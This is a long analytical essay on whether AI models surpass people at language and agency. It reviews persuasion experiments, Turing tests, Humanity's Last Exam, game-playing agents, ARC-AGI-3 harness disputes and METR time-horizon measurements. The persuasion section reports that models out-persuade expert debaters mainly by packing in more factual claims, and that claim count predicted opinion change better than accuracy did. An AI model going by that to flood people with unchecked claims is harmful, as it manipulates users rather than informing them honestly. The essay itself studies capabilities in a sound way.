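Good prediction doesn't guarantee planning either. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a puzzle that is easy to solve by looking ahead, but that models trained in the ordinary way could not learn.

In this puzzle, five roads lead out of a town. The roads never meet again, and each passes through a few villages. The model gets a shuffled list of all the road segments, along with the names of the town and the last village on one road. It must list the stops from the town to that village. The easy way is to work backward from that village, because only one segment leads into each village.

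Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 of these puzzles until the networks could solve every one. They used a small transformer, a larger one called GPT-2 large that had already been trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, which has a different design. On new puzzles with the same layout, the networks did about as well as picking a road at random, which is right one time in five when there are five roads.

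Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the way the networks were trained. During training, a language model is given the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. To predict the fourth stop, it only has to look up the segment that starts at the third. They call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's movements. Once the network has learned the cheat, only the first stop is left to learn. Finding it takes a chain of backward steps, and the network gets no credit for a chain that is nearly right.

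Three checks support this explanation:

- When the experimenters gave a network a random first stop, it nearly always followed that road to the end, whether or not it led to the right village.
- When they trained networks to write the route backwards, so that no stop required looking ahead, even networks trained from scratch learned to solve the puzzle.
- When they replaced the correct answer so far with meaningless placeholders, the cheat became impossible. Some networks then learned the easier layouts, though in most cases the task became too hard for them to learn at all.

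The network goes wrong at the first stop, and it has never learned a plan that a scaffold could help it follow. This failure is different from the build-up of small errors on long tasks.

But the puzzle is limited as evidence about current models. The networks were small, and they had to name the first stop immediately. A model that writes out its working before it answers could list the stops backwards and then copy them in the right order. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect the same trouble affects stories, where an author has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict it will later resolve. They expect models trained this way to produce arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings, but they didn't test that. They did show that a network can predict most of the tokens in an answer very well and still have no plan, so scores for prediction shouldn't count as evidence of planning.

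### Persuading people

Persuasion is a task that people care about and train for. In 2026 researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute tested language models against some of the best persuaders they could hire. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion.

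In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a human or a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The researchers didn't tell anyone whether their partner was human. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

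| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

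The human side was much stronger than in most contests of this kind. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They spent another eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Even so, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

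Much of the models' advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the models' replies were limited to human length and speed. The models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points, even though the slowed models averaged 6.4 turns per conversation compared with the debaters' 4.7.

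The slowed models made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across both humans and models, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their minds. It was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims, which is worrying. So the models seem to win by fitting more material into a conversation, and there is no sign that they are more persuasive in 55 words than a good debater is.

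The rules widened the gap in speed. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and didn't let people type while waiting for a reply. A human campaigner with a file of prepared paragraphs might do better. But the AI's speed and wide supply of facts are real abilities that no debater could match unaided.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against eighteen canvassers from a firm that had previously raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The stakes were very small, and persuading a stranger to give away some of a bonus they have just received differs from signing them up for a monthly donation.

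Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those from the first three experiments who replied, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the models nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

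On this evidence, models are superhuman at changing strangers' minds in short text exchanges, even compared with experts. The evidence doesn't cover persuasion by friends or doctors, whom people already trust, or conversations in which people can see and hear each other.

### Passing for a person

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave judges five minutes to chat with both at once. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36 per cent of the time when it was not.

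Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that such tests are too short and their judges too poorly motivated. They note that only 76 per cent of Jones and Bergen's judges recognised ELIZA, a simple chat program from 1966, as the machine. In their own stricter version, they paid judges a bonus for correct answers, and the judges identified the machine 71 per cent of the time when it had a persona and 93 per cent when it didn't. However, they tested only a tiny model, Llama 3.2 1B, so their result shows that test design matters but is weak evidence about leading models.

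A test in Finland addresses part of the criticism. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) set no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, since models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written standard. The model wrote its own instructions for playing a human. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided.

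With so few judges, their true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. A model can also "pass" a small test easily, because it passes if the judges' success rate doesn't differ measurably from chance. Many judges took slang and loose grammar as signs of a person, and were wrong more often than right when they did. Judges did better when they asked about personal memories and tastes.

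Even a perfect result on this test wouldn't be superhuman. Rahimov and colleagues point out that if a machine were exactly like a person, judges should mistake it for the human half the time. GPT-4.5's score of 73 per cent means that it matched the judges' idea of a human better than the real humans did, so the score reflects the judges' expectations as much as the model's command of English.

### Humanity's Last Exam

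Written exams can, in principle, test for ability beyond human level. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. Specialists in many fields wrote its roughly 2,500 questions, most of which are text-only and some of which include pictures. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0 per cent at the time. In September 2026 the best score on the text-only questions was 61.4 per cent.

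Two features of the testing may have contributed to the 53-point gain, but neither could account for more than a small part of it. The makers had dropped questions that the models of the time could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. The two figures also come from slightly different sets of questions.

The exam has no human score for comparison. A specialist who can answer the questions on Roman inscriptions would probably fail most of those on chemistry and algebra, so a model that scores 61.4 per cent can very likely answer more of the questions than any single person. Together, the specialists who wrote the questions could answer nearly all of them. The model is then superhuman compared with any individual, but not with humanity as a whole. The exam also tests knowledge and reasoning more than language, though defenders of step 1 usually count all three together.

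### Speech and other weak points

People were still well ahead of machines in spoken conversation when researchers last compared them. *Human or Machine?* (2026) is a Turing test for systems that listen and talk. Judges took real people for human 86.7 per cent of the time in English and 70.0 per cent in Chinese. The best systems reached 37.8 per cent in English and 36.6 per cent in Chinese, and GPT-4o reached 25.9 and 23.0 per cent. Newer systems may have narrowed the gap, since systems such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are more than a year old.

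In written group chats, models pass for people only some of the time. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into anonymous chats of four participants. After three minutes, each person and model had to say which of the others were human. Some participants mistook models for people, and Di Maio and colleagues conclude that human writing can still be recognised, but not always. The finding is tentative because only 17 people took part.

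Models also do poorly on some subjects in text. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't convincingly discuss fear or the discipline of training.

### The language half of step 1

The claim of superhuman ability is much closer to the truth for language than for vision. In short written exchanges, leading models know more than any one person, write far faster and persuade strangers better than world-champion debaters do. A new agent built on such a model would probably inherit these advantages, since most of them come from how much text the model was trained on and how fast it runs. Step 4 is therefore better supported for language than for vision.

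The claim that models "surpass people at language" is still too broad. At equal length and speed, the models only tied with the debaters, and in speech the best evidence is that people do better. Nearly all of these contests were also short. A five-minute chat or a single exam answer requires far less planning than a long report or a month of negotiations. A model that failed at one of those longer tasks might lack agency rather than language ability, and none of these contests could be used to distinguish the two.

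## Agents tested in games and unfamiliar simulated worlds

Programs could carry out long plans better than any person years before language models could write a decent essay. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. A game of Go often lasts more than 150 moves, and the opponent keeps disrupting the player's plans, so winning takes agency in the full sense. Step 2 therefore can't be the claim that networks lack agency altogether.

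### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero plan

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves to choose from, so no program can examine every continuation. AlphaGo used neural networks to decide which ones were worth examining. Silver, Huang and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2016:

1. A "policy network" learned to predict the next move from 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It was right 57 per cent of the time.
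2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the winner's moves more likely.
3. A "value network" learned from the copy's games to look at a position and estimate who would win.
4. During a match, a search program used the networks to try out continuations, one after another, and played the move it had tried most often.

For each move, the search records the average result (Q), the number of tries (N) and the policy network's probability (P). It then tries the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.4 and another 0.05. After nine tries of the first move, its P/(1 + N) has fallen from 0.4 to 0.04, below the untried move's 0.05, so the search tries the second move unless the first has produced better results. When the search reaches a new position,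 it estimates the winner from there and uses the estimate to update Q for every move that led to the position.

AlphaZero, from 2017, needed no human games. One network, starting from random weights, gives both the move probabilities (p) and the expected result (v). It plays against itself with a search before every move. Because the search looks ahead, the share of tries it gives each move (π) is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

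(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the final result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is the penalty that language models train on, with the search's preferences in place of the next word. A better network makes the search better, and the better search gives the network better examples to learn from.

In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. It then won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program far stronger than any human.

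### Learned rules, Atari and Minecraft

AlphaZero's search still relied on a program that applied the game's rules to work out the position after any move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned a substitute for that program. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, another predicts how those numbers and the score will change after an action, and a third gives move probabilities and an expected result. The search runs entirely on these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and set records on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari video games. But it scored below the human baseline on six of them, including Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points.

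Agent57 (2020) was the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games. The baseline was set by a professional games tester with about two hours' practice on each game, whose scores were far below the best human scores. Agent57 gave itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, which kept it exploring when the game offered no points. It also learned strategies ranging from exploratory to score-seeking, and a separate controller chose between them. On the game that took it longest to learn, Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to beat the tester, or about 42 years of play at 60 frames a second. By 2022 a successor had cut this to 390 million frames, or 75 days.

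DreamerV3 (2023) trained mostly on sequences of events generated by its own learned model of its environment. Using the same settings for every task, it did well on more than 150 tasks and was the first program to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft without human examples. Finding them required gathering wood, making tools and mining in the right order. The experimenters rewarded it at each of twelve milestones and trained it for 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time.

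These agents all had a simulator that could be restarted at will, a score that showed how well they were doing, and vast amounts of practice. A new office job offers none of these. The agents also didn't carry their skills from one game to the next. AlphaZero used the same general method to learn Go and chess, but it trained a separate network for each game, so its skill at Go didn't help it play chess.

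Step 2 is plausible only if the missing ability is agency in open and unfamiliar settings, where the agent must discover the goal and learn how the world works without years of practice.

### A game without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games made to measure how agents cope with unfamiliar settings. The foundation published 25 of the games, keeps 55 for testing commercial models and reserves the other 55 for a competition.

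Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and the game advances only when the player acts. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, explains that the designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They allowed only ideas that people acquire very early, for example that objects persist, fall and bounce. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

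Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. A model is told essentially only that it is playing a game, should try to win, and should reply with an action. It must explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and then plan. It receives each picture as text, so its trouble with real photographs matters less here.

People learn these games with little practice. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded 64 paid participants thinking aloud as they played the public games. Their 144 successful runs averaged about 950 actions, compared with the billions of frames Agent57 needed.

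### How the scoring works

The test counts every action an agent takes, including exploratory ones. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, up to 115 per cent. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

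The score therefore measures efficiency as well as progress through the levels. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 per cent. One that plays the first three of five levels at the baseline rate and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise programs that try everything blindly. momom2, a forum commentator, objects that squaring punishes less efficient play too harshly and that the human baseline is very noisy.

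The baseline comes from 486 members of the public tested at a centre in San Francisco. They got at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they solved. Ten first-time players tried each game and had up to 30 minutes to finish it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people did.

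The foundation's claim that humans can solve all the games means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one, though for many games six or more did. People who gave up on a level don't count towards its baseline, so on the hardest levels the agent is compared only with the people who did well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the average is bound to fall short of 100 per cent if many testers left games unfinished.

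At first the baseline was the second-best of the ten players. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, under the old baseline, a single unusually efficient run could set the standard for a level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a best score at release of 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Under the median baseline, the best score at release became 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6.

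### From 0.5 per cent to 99.9

Language models at first did worse than much simpler programs. The winner of a 2025 preview contest was a convolutional network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It mostly found answers by efficient trial and error, but no leading language model reached even 1 per cent on the full test at release.

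The scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Games | Standard harness | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | semi-private | 0.50% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | semi-private | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | semi-private | 30.16% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

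"Semi-private" refers to the 55 games kept for testing commercial models. The foundation has to send these games to the companies' servers to run the test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was time to test the model only at its "high" reasoning-effort setting. The model also beat five public games that no model had finished before.

Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores date from the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned each game into a compact set of rules in its own notation, recording where objects were and which moves came next. MuZero also planned with a model of the game that it had built itself, but only after an enormous amount of practice. With OpenAI's context management and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

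Once machines learned to win, they no longer needed more exploration than people, contrary to what the foundation had expected. But people still cost less. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the testers' fees came to about $13 a game before bonuses.

### Which score counts

The dispute over the two figures began in July, when OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. A reasoning model writes out private working before it answers, but the official harness discarded this after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It still had access to its past moves and short notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest parts. A picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 pictures, few for a game that takes people hundreds of moves.

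When OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. One setting keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it.

In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that are open to every customer. He admitted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were reported. The foundation now publishes results from two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the "Provider Adapter"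 uses the company's own system for managing context.

The standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies. TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

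The 99.9 per cent figure is more informative for comparing GPT-6 Astra with people, because the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every key press and there seems to be little reason to require that of a machine. However, outsiders can't read the private reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves, so they can't check exactly what the model remembered.

### Model or surrounding code

The ARC-AGI-3 results are unusually good evidence on whether agency lies in the model or in the harness (the code around it), because some comparisons changed only one of the two. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness added 55 points, and changing the harness while keeping GPT-6 Astra added another 37.

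The second gain doesn't mean that the harness did the planning. It contained no strategy for the games and mainly stopped throwing away the model's own thoughts. The scores at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
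| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning a model can do per turn matters a great deal when it has to work out the game afresh every turn, but a little is enough when it can remember what it worked out earlier. Oddly, GPT-6 Astra did better on the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a low amount. This could be chance, since ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages, or the model may have done more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

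When programmers write strategies into a harness, part of the agency comes from them. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation concluded that the model could read the grid well enough, and that strategies people wrote for some games didn't transfer to others.

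Two companies that sell software for building agents have reported better results, though neither is an independent tester. Strands Agents claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with a general-purpose harness, more than three times the model's official score. Agno reports 96.15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from a "cold" start, and 100 per cent in two runs that began with notes from earlier attempts. Public games are easy to prepare for, and the foundation has released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves. But if the cold run is sound, models from July could already play these games well when given better memory and tools.

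GPT-6 Astra can also write some of its own scaffold, so the division between the model and the code around it isn't fixed. When the foundation let it run code in a harness called PRO-LONG, it wrote a maze solver for the game with guards, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so comparing its performance here with theirs isn't fair.

This makes step 3 look easier and less dramatic. Better record-keeping supplied a large share of the missing performance on this test, and it is hardly a new kind of learning algorithm. The rest came from better models, and we can't tell from the scores whether those models improved through one new method or many small changes.

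### How unfamiliar the games were

A model can prepare for a secret game by practising on others of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company could generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train a model on the successful reasoning. On an older ARC test, Gemini 3's reasoning used the test's colour code, which its instructions hadn't mentioned, so it had probably seen such puzzles in training.

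Claude Opus 5 may also have been trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the test's format was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a game built from common rules, but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't establish how Anthropic trained the model. Without a similar private test of GPT-6 Astra, its ARC-AGI-3 score is strong evidence that it can learn new games of this kind, but weaker evidence that it can learn anything new.

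People have usually played video games before too, so it is fair for an agent to have some experience of the genre. The small size of these worlds is a more serious limit. The median attempt by a human tester lasted 7.4 minutes. Each game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and changes only when the player moves. ARC Prize gives these reasons, among others, for not calling GPT-6 Astra AGI, even though it calls the result a step change.

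Step 2 nevertheless needs narrowing again. By September 2026, an agent could explore a small, closed world without instructions, discover the goal and reach it in fewer actions than a typical successful human player. Many people who said that language models lacked agency meant that they couldn't explore, set goals and plan. If agency is still the main thing missing, it must be missing on longer tasks or in messier settings.

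### Longer games and three-dimensional worlds

Commercial games partly test this, since some take many hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from the screen alone and beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after its training data ended. Both results are impressive, but the internet has many guides to Pokémon and the first Slay the Spire. Finishing a game is also much easier than playing it better than people.

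Three-dimensional worlds are harder because the agent has to find its way using what it sees, often while things keep moving. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, combined a Gemini language model with training in several commercial 3D games. It works from the picture on the screen and can follow instructions in games it hasn't trained on. DeepMind said it still struggled with very long tasks and had a short memory of what it had done. SIMA 2 is older than the big gains on ARC-AGI-3, so its failures are poor evidence of what an agent built on a late-2026 model could do. But better record-keeping alone wouldn't be enough if the agent misread the screen. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the weaknesses in machine vision by sending its pictures as text, but those weaknesses would matter again in a 3D world.

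## How long a task language-model agents can complete

A typical human attempt at one of the ARC-AGI-3 games lasted less than eight minutes. If agency is still the main thing that agents lack, they should fall short of people on work that takes people hours or days. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has tracked this since 2025 using the time horizon. This is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the person, so the time horizon reflects how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can run unattended.

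### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four stages:

1. They collected 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a trading simulator run thirty times faster takes eight.
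2. They paid skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the length.
3. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure.
4. They fitted a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, and read off the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

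The curve is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted to the agent's results. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the odds of success equal (h/t) raised to the power β. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the odds of success are 4 to 1 (80 per cent) on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 (20 per cent) on a four-hour task.

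METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. Fixing a complicated program is a long task if each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand, and this kind of work needs agency.

The professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and their failures don't count towards a task's length. An agent that fails half the time is therefore not necessarily doing worse than the professionals did.

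### From minutes to hours

The horizons of leading models have grown about two-hundredfold in three years:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | METR's result: May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

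The first four values come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models in January on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The uncertainty is large, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 per cent. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which already includes this correction. The entry for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound, because METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

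People quote very different speeds for this growth, and most of the disagreement is about which years to include:

| Period | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first row of the enlarged set uses the original estimates for the oldest models. Kwa and colleagues' figure, from the models available in early 2025, was 207 days.) Changing the tasks made growth since 2023 look faster because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. The estimate of GPT-4's horizon fell by 35 per cent, and that of GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent.

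The choice of period greatly affects the "within years" claim in step 3. Going from 12 hours to a working month, which is about 167 hours, takes 3.8 doublings. That would take eleven months at one doubling every 89 days, or two years at one every 196 days. Training models to reason at length before they answer may have caused some of the acceleration, but nobody knows whether the faster rate will last.

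Part of the acceleration may also come from the use of human time to measure difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can just manage three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to manage 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range during 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes.

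But the easy stretch can't explain the fast growth that came after it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 113 days.

The trend is also more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The study couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

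### Is failure equally likely in every minute?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of getting through a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50 per cent horizon. The agent has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does. This is the same idea as the agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, so if Ord's model is correct, small errors alone could explain the agency overhang. An agent with half the failure rate would have twice the horizon.

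Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives the model's prediction for the 80 per cent horizon, t = h × log₂(1.25), or 0.32h. On the original set of tasks, METR measured a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. From that, the model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

The agent was therefore less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model implies, given how well it did on long ones. On METR's fitted curve, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only about a third. Length matters, but many of the agent's failures must have some other cause.

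This comparison alone isn't strong evidence. The interval for the 289-minute estimate extended down to 110 minutes, and a true 50 per cent horizon of 110 minutes would predict an 80 per cent horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the measured 27. Both measurements also predate the March correction. But Kwa and colleagues had already found a similar shortfall in other models, whose 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons, when the half-life model predicts about three times.

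Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks an agent's risk of failing falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The hazard rate is the risk that an agent that hasn't failed yet will fail in the next minute. The evidence comes from fitting a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the timescale. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1 and declines if κ is below 1. The fitted values of κ were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

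If the risk of failure fell during a task, an agent that got safely through the first hour would have a better chance of getting through the second. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a curve with κ below 1 can't establish that the risk falls, because such a curve also appears if the risk is constant within every task but differs between tasks.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half its tasks, which suit it, and 1 hour on the other half, which don't. Its risk of failure per minute stays constant within each task. Across all the tasks, its 50 per cent horizon is about 195 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon is about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21 instead of the 0.32 that a single constant risk would give. Somebody who saw only the average results would conclude that the risk declines during a task.

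Running the same agent on the same task repeatedly can separate the two explanations, and METR has some results of this kind. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon on the original tasks was 137 minutes, in the middle of this range. METR currently runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every task, six runs would all have the same result only about 3 per cent of the time, but METR found uniform results on about two-thirds of tasks.

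Tasks of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty for an agent. This is a problem for the simplest version of step 2, in which an agent can do each part of a long task but eventually loses its way. If it lost its way at random, it would often succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. An agent that fails the same task six times out of six more likely lacks something that task requires. The missing ability could still be a way of planning that kind of task, and success rates alone can't rule this out.

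### Why the runs failed

Kwa and colleagues also read the records of failed runs and sorted the failures by cause. They compared a November 2023 version of GPT-4 with o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
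| Repeating actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
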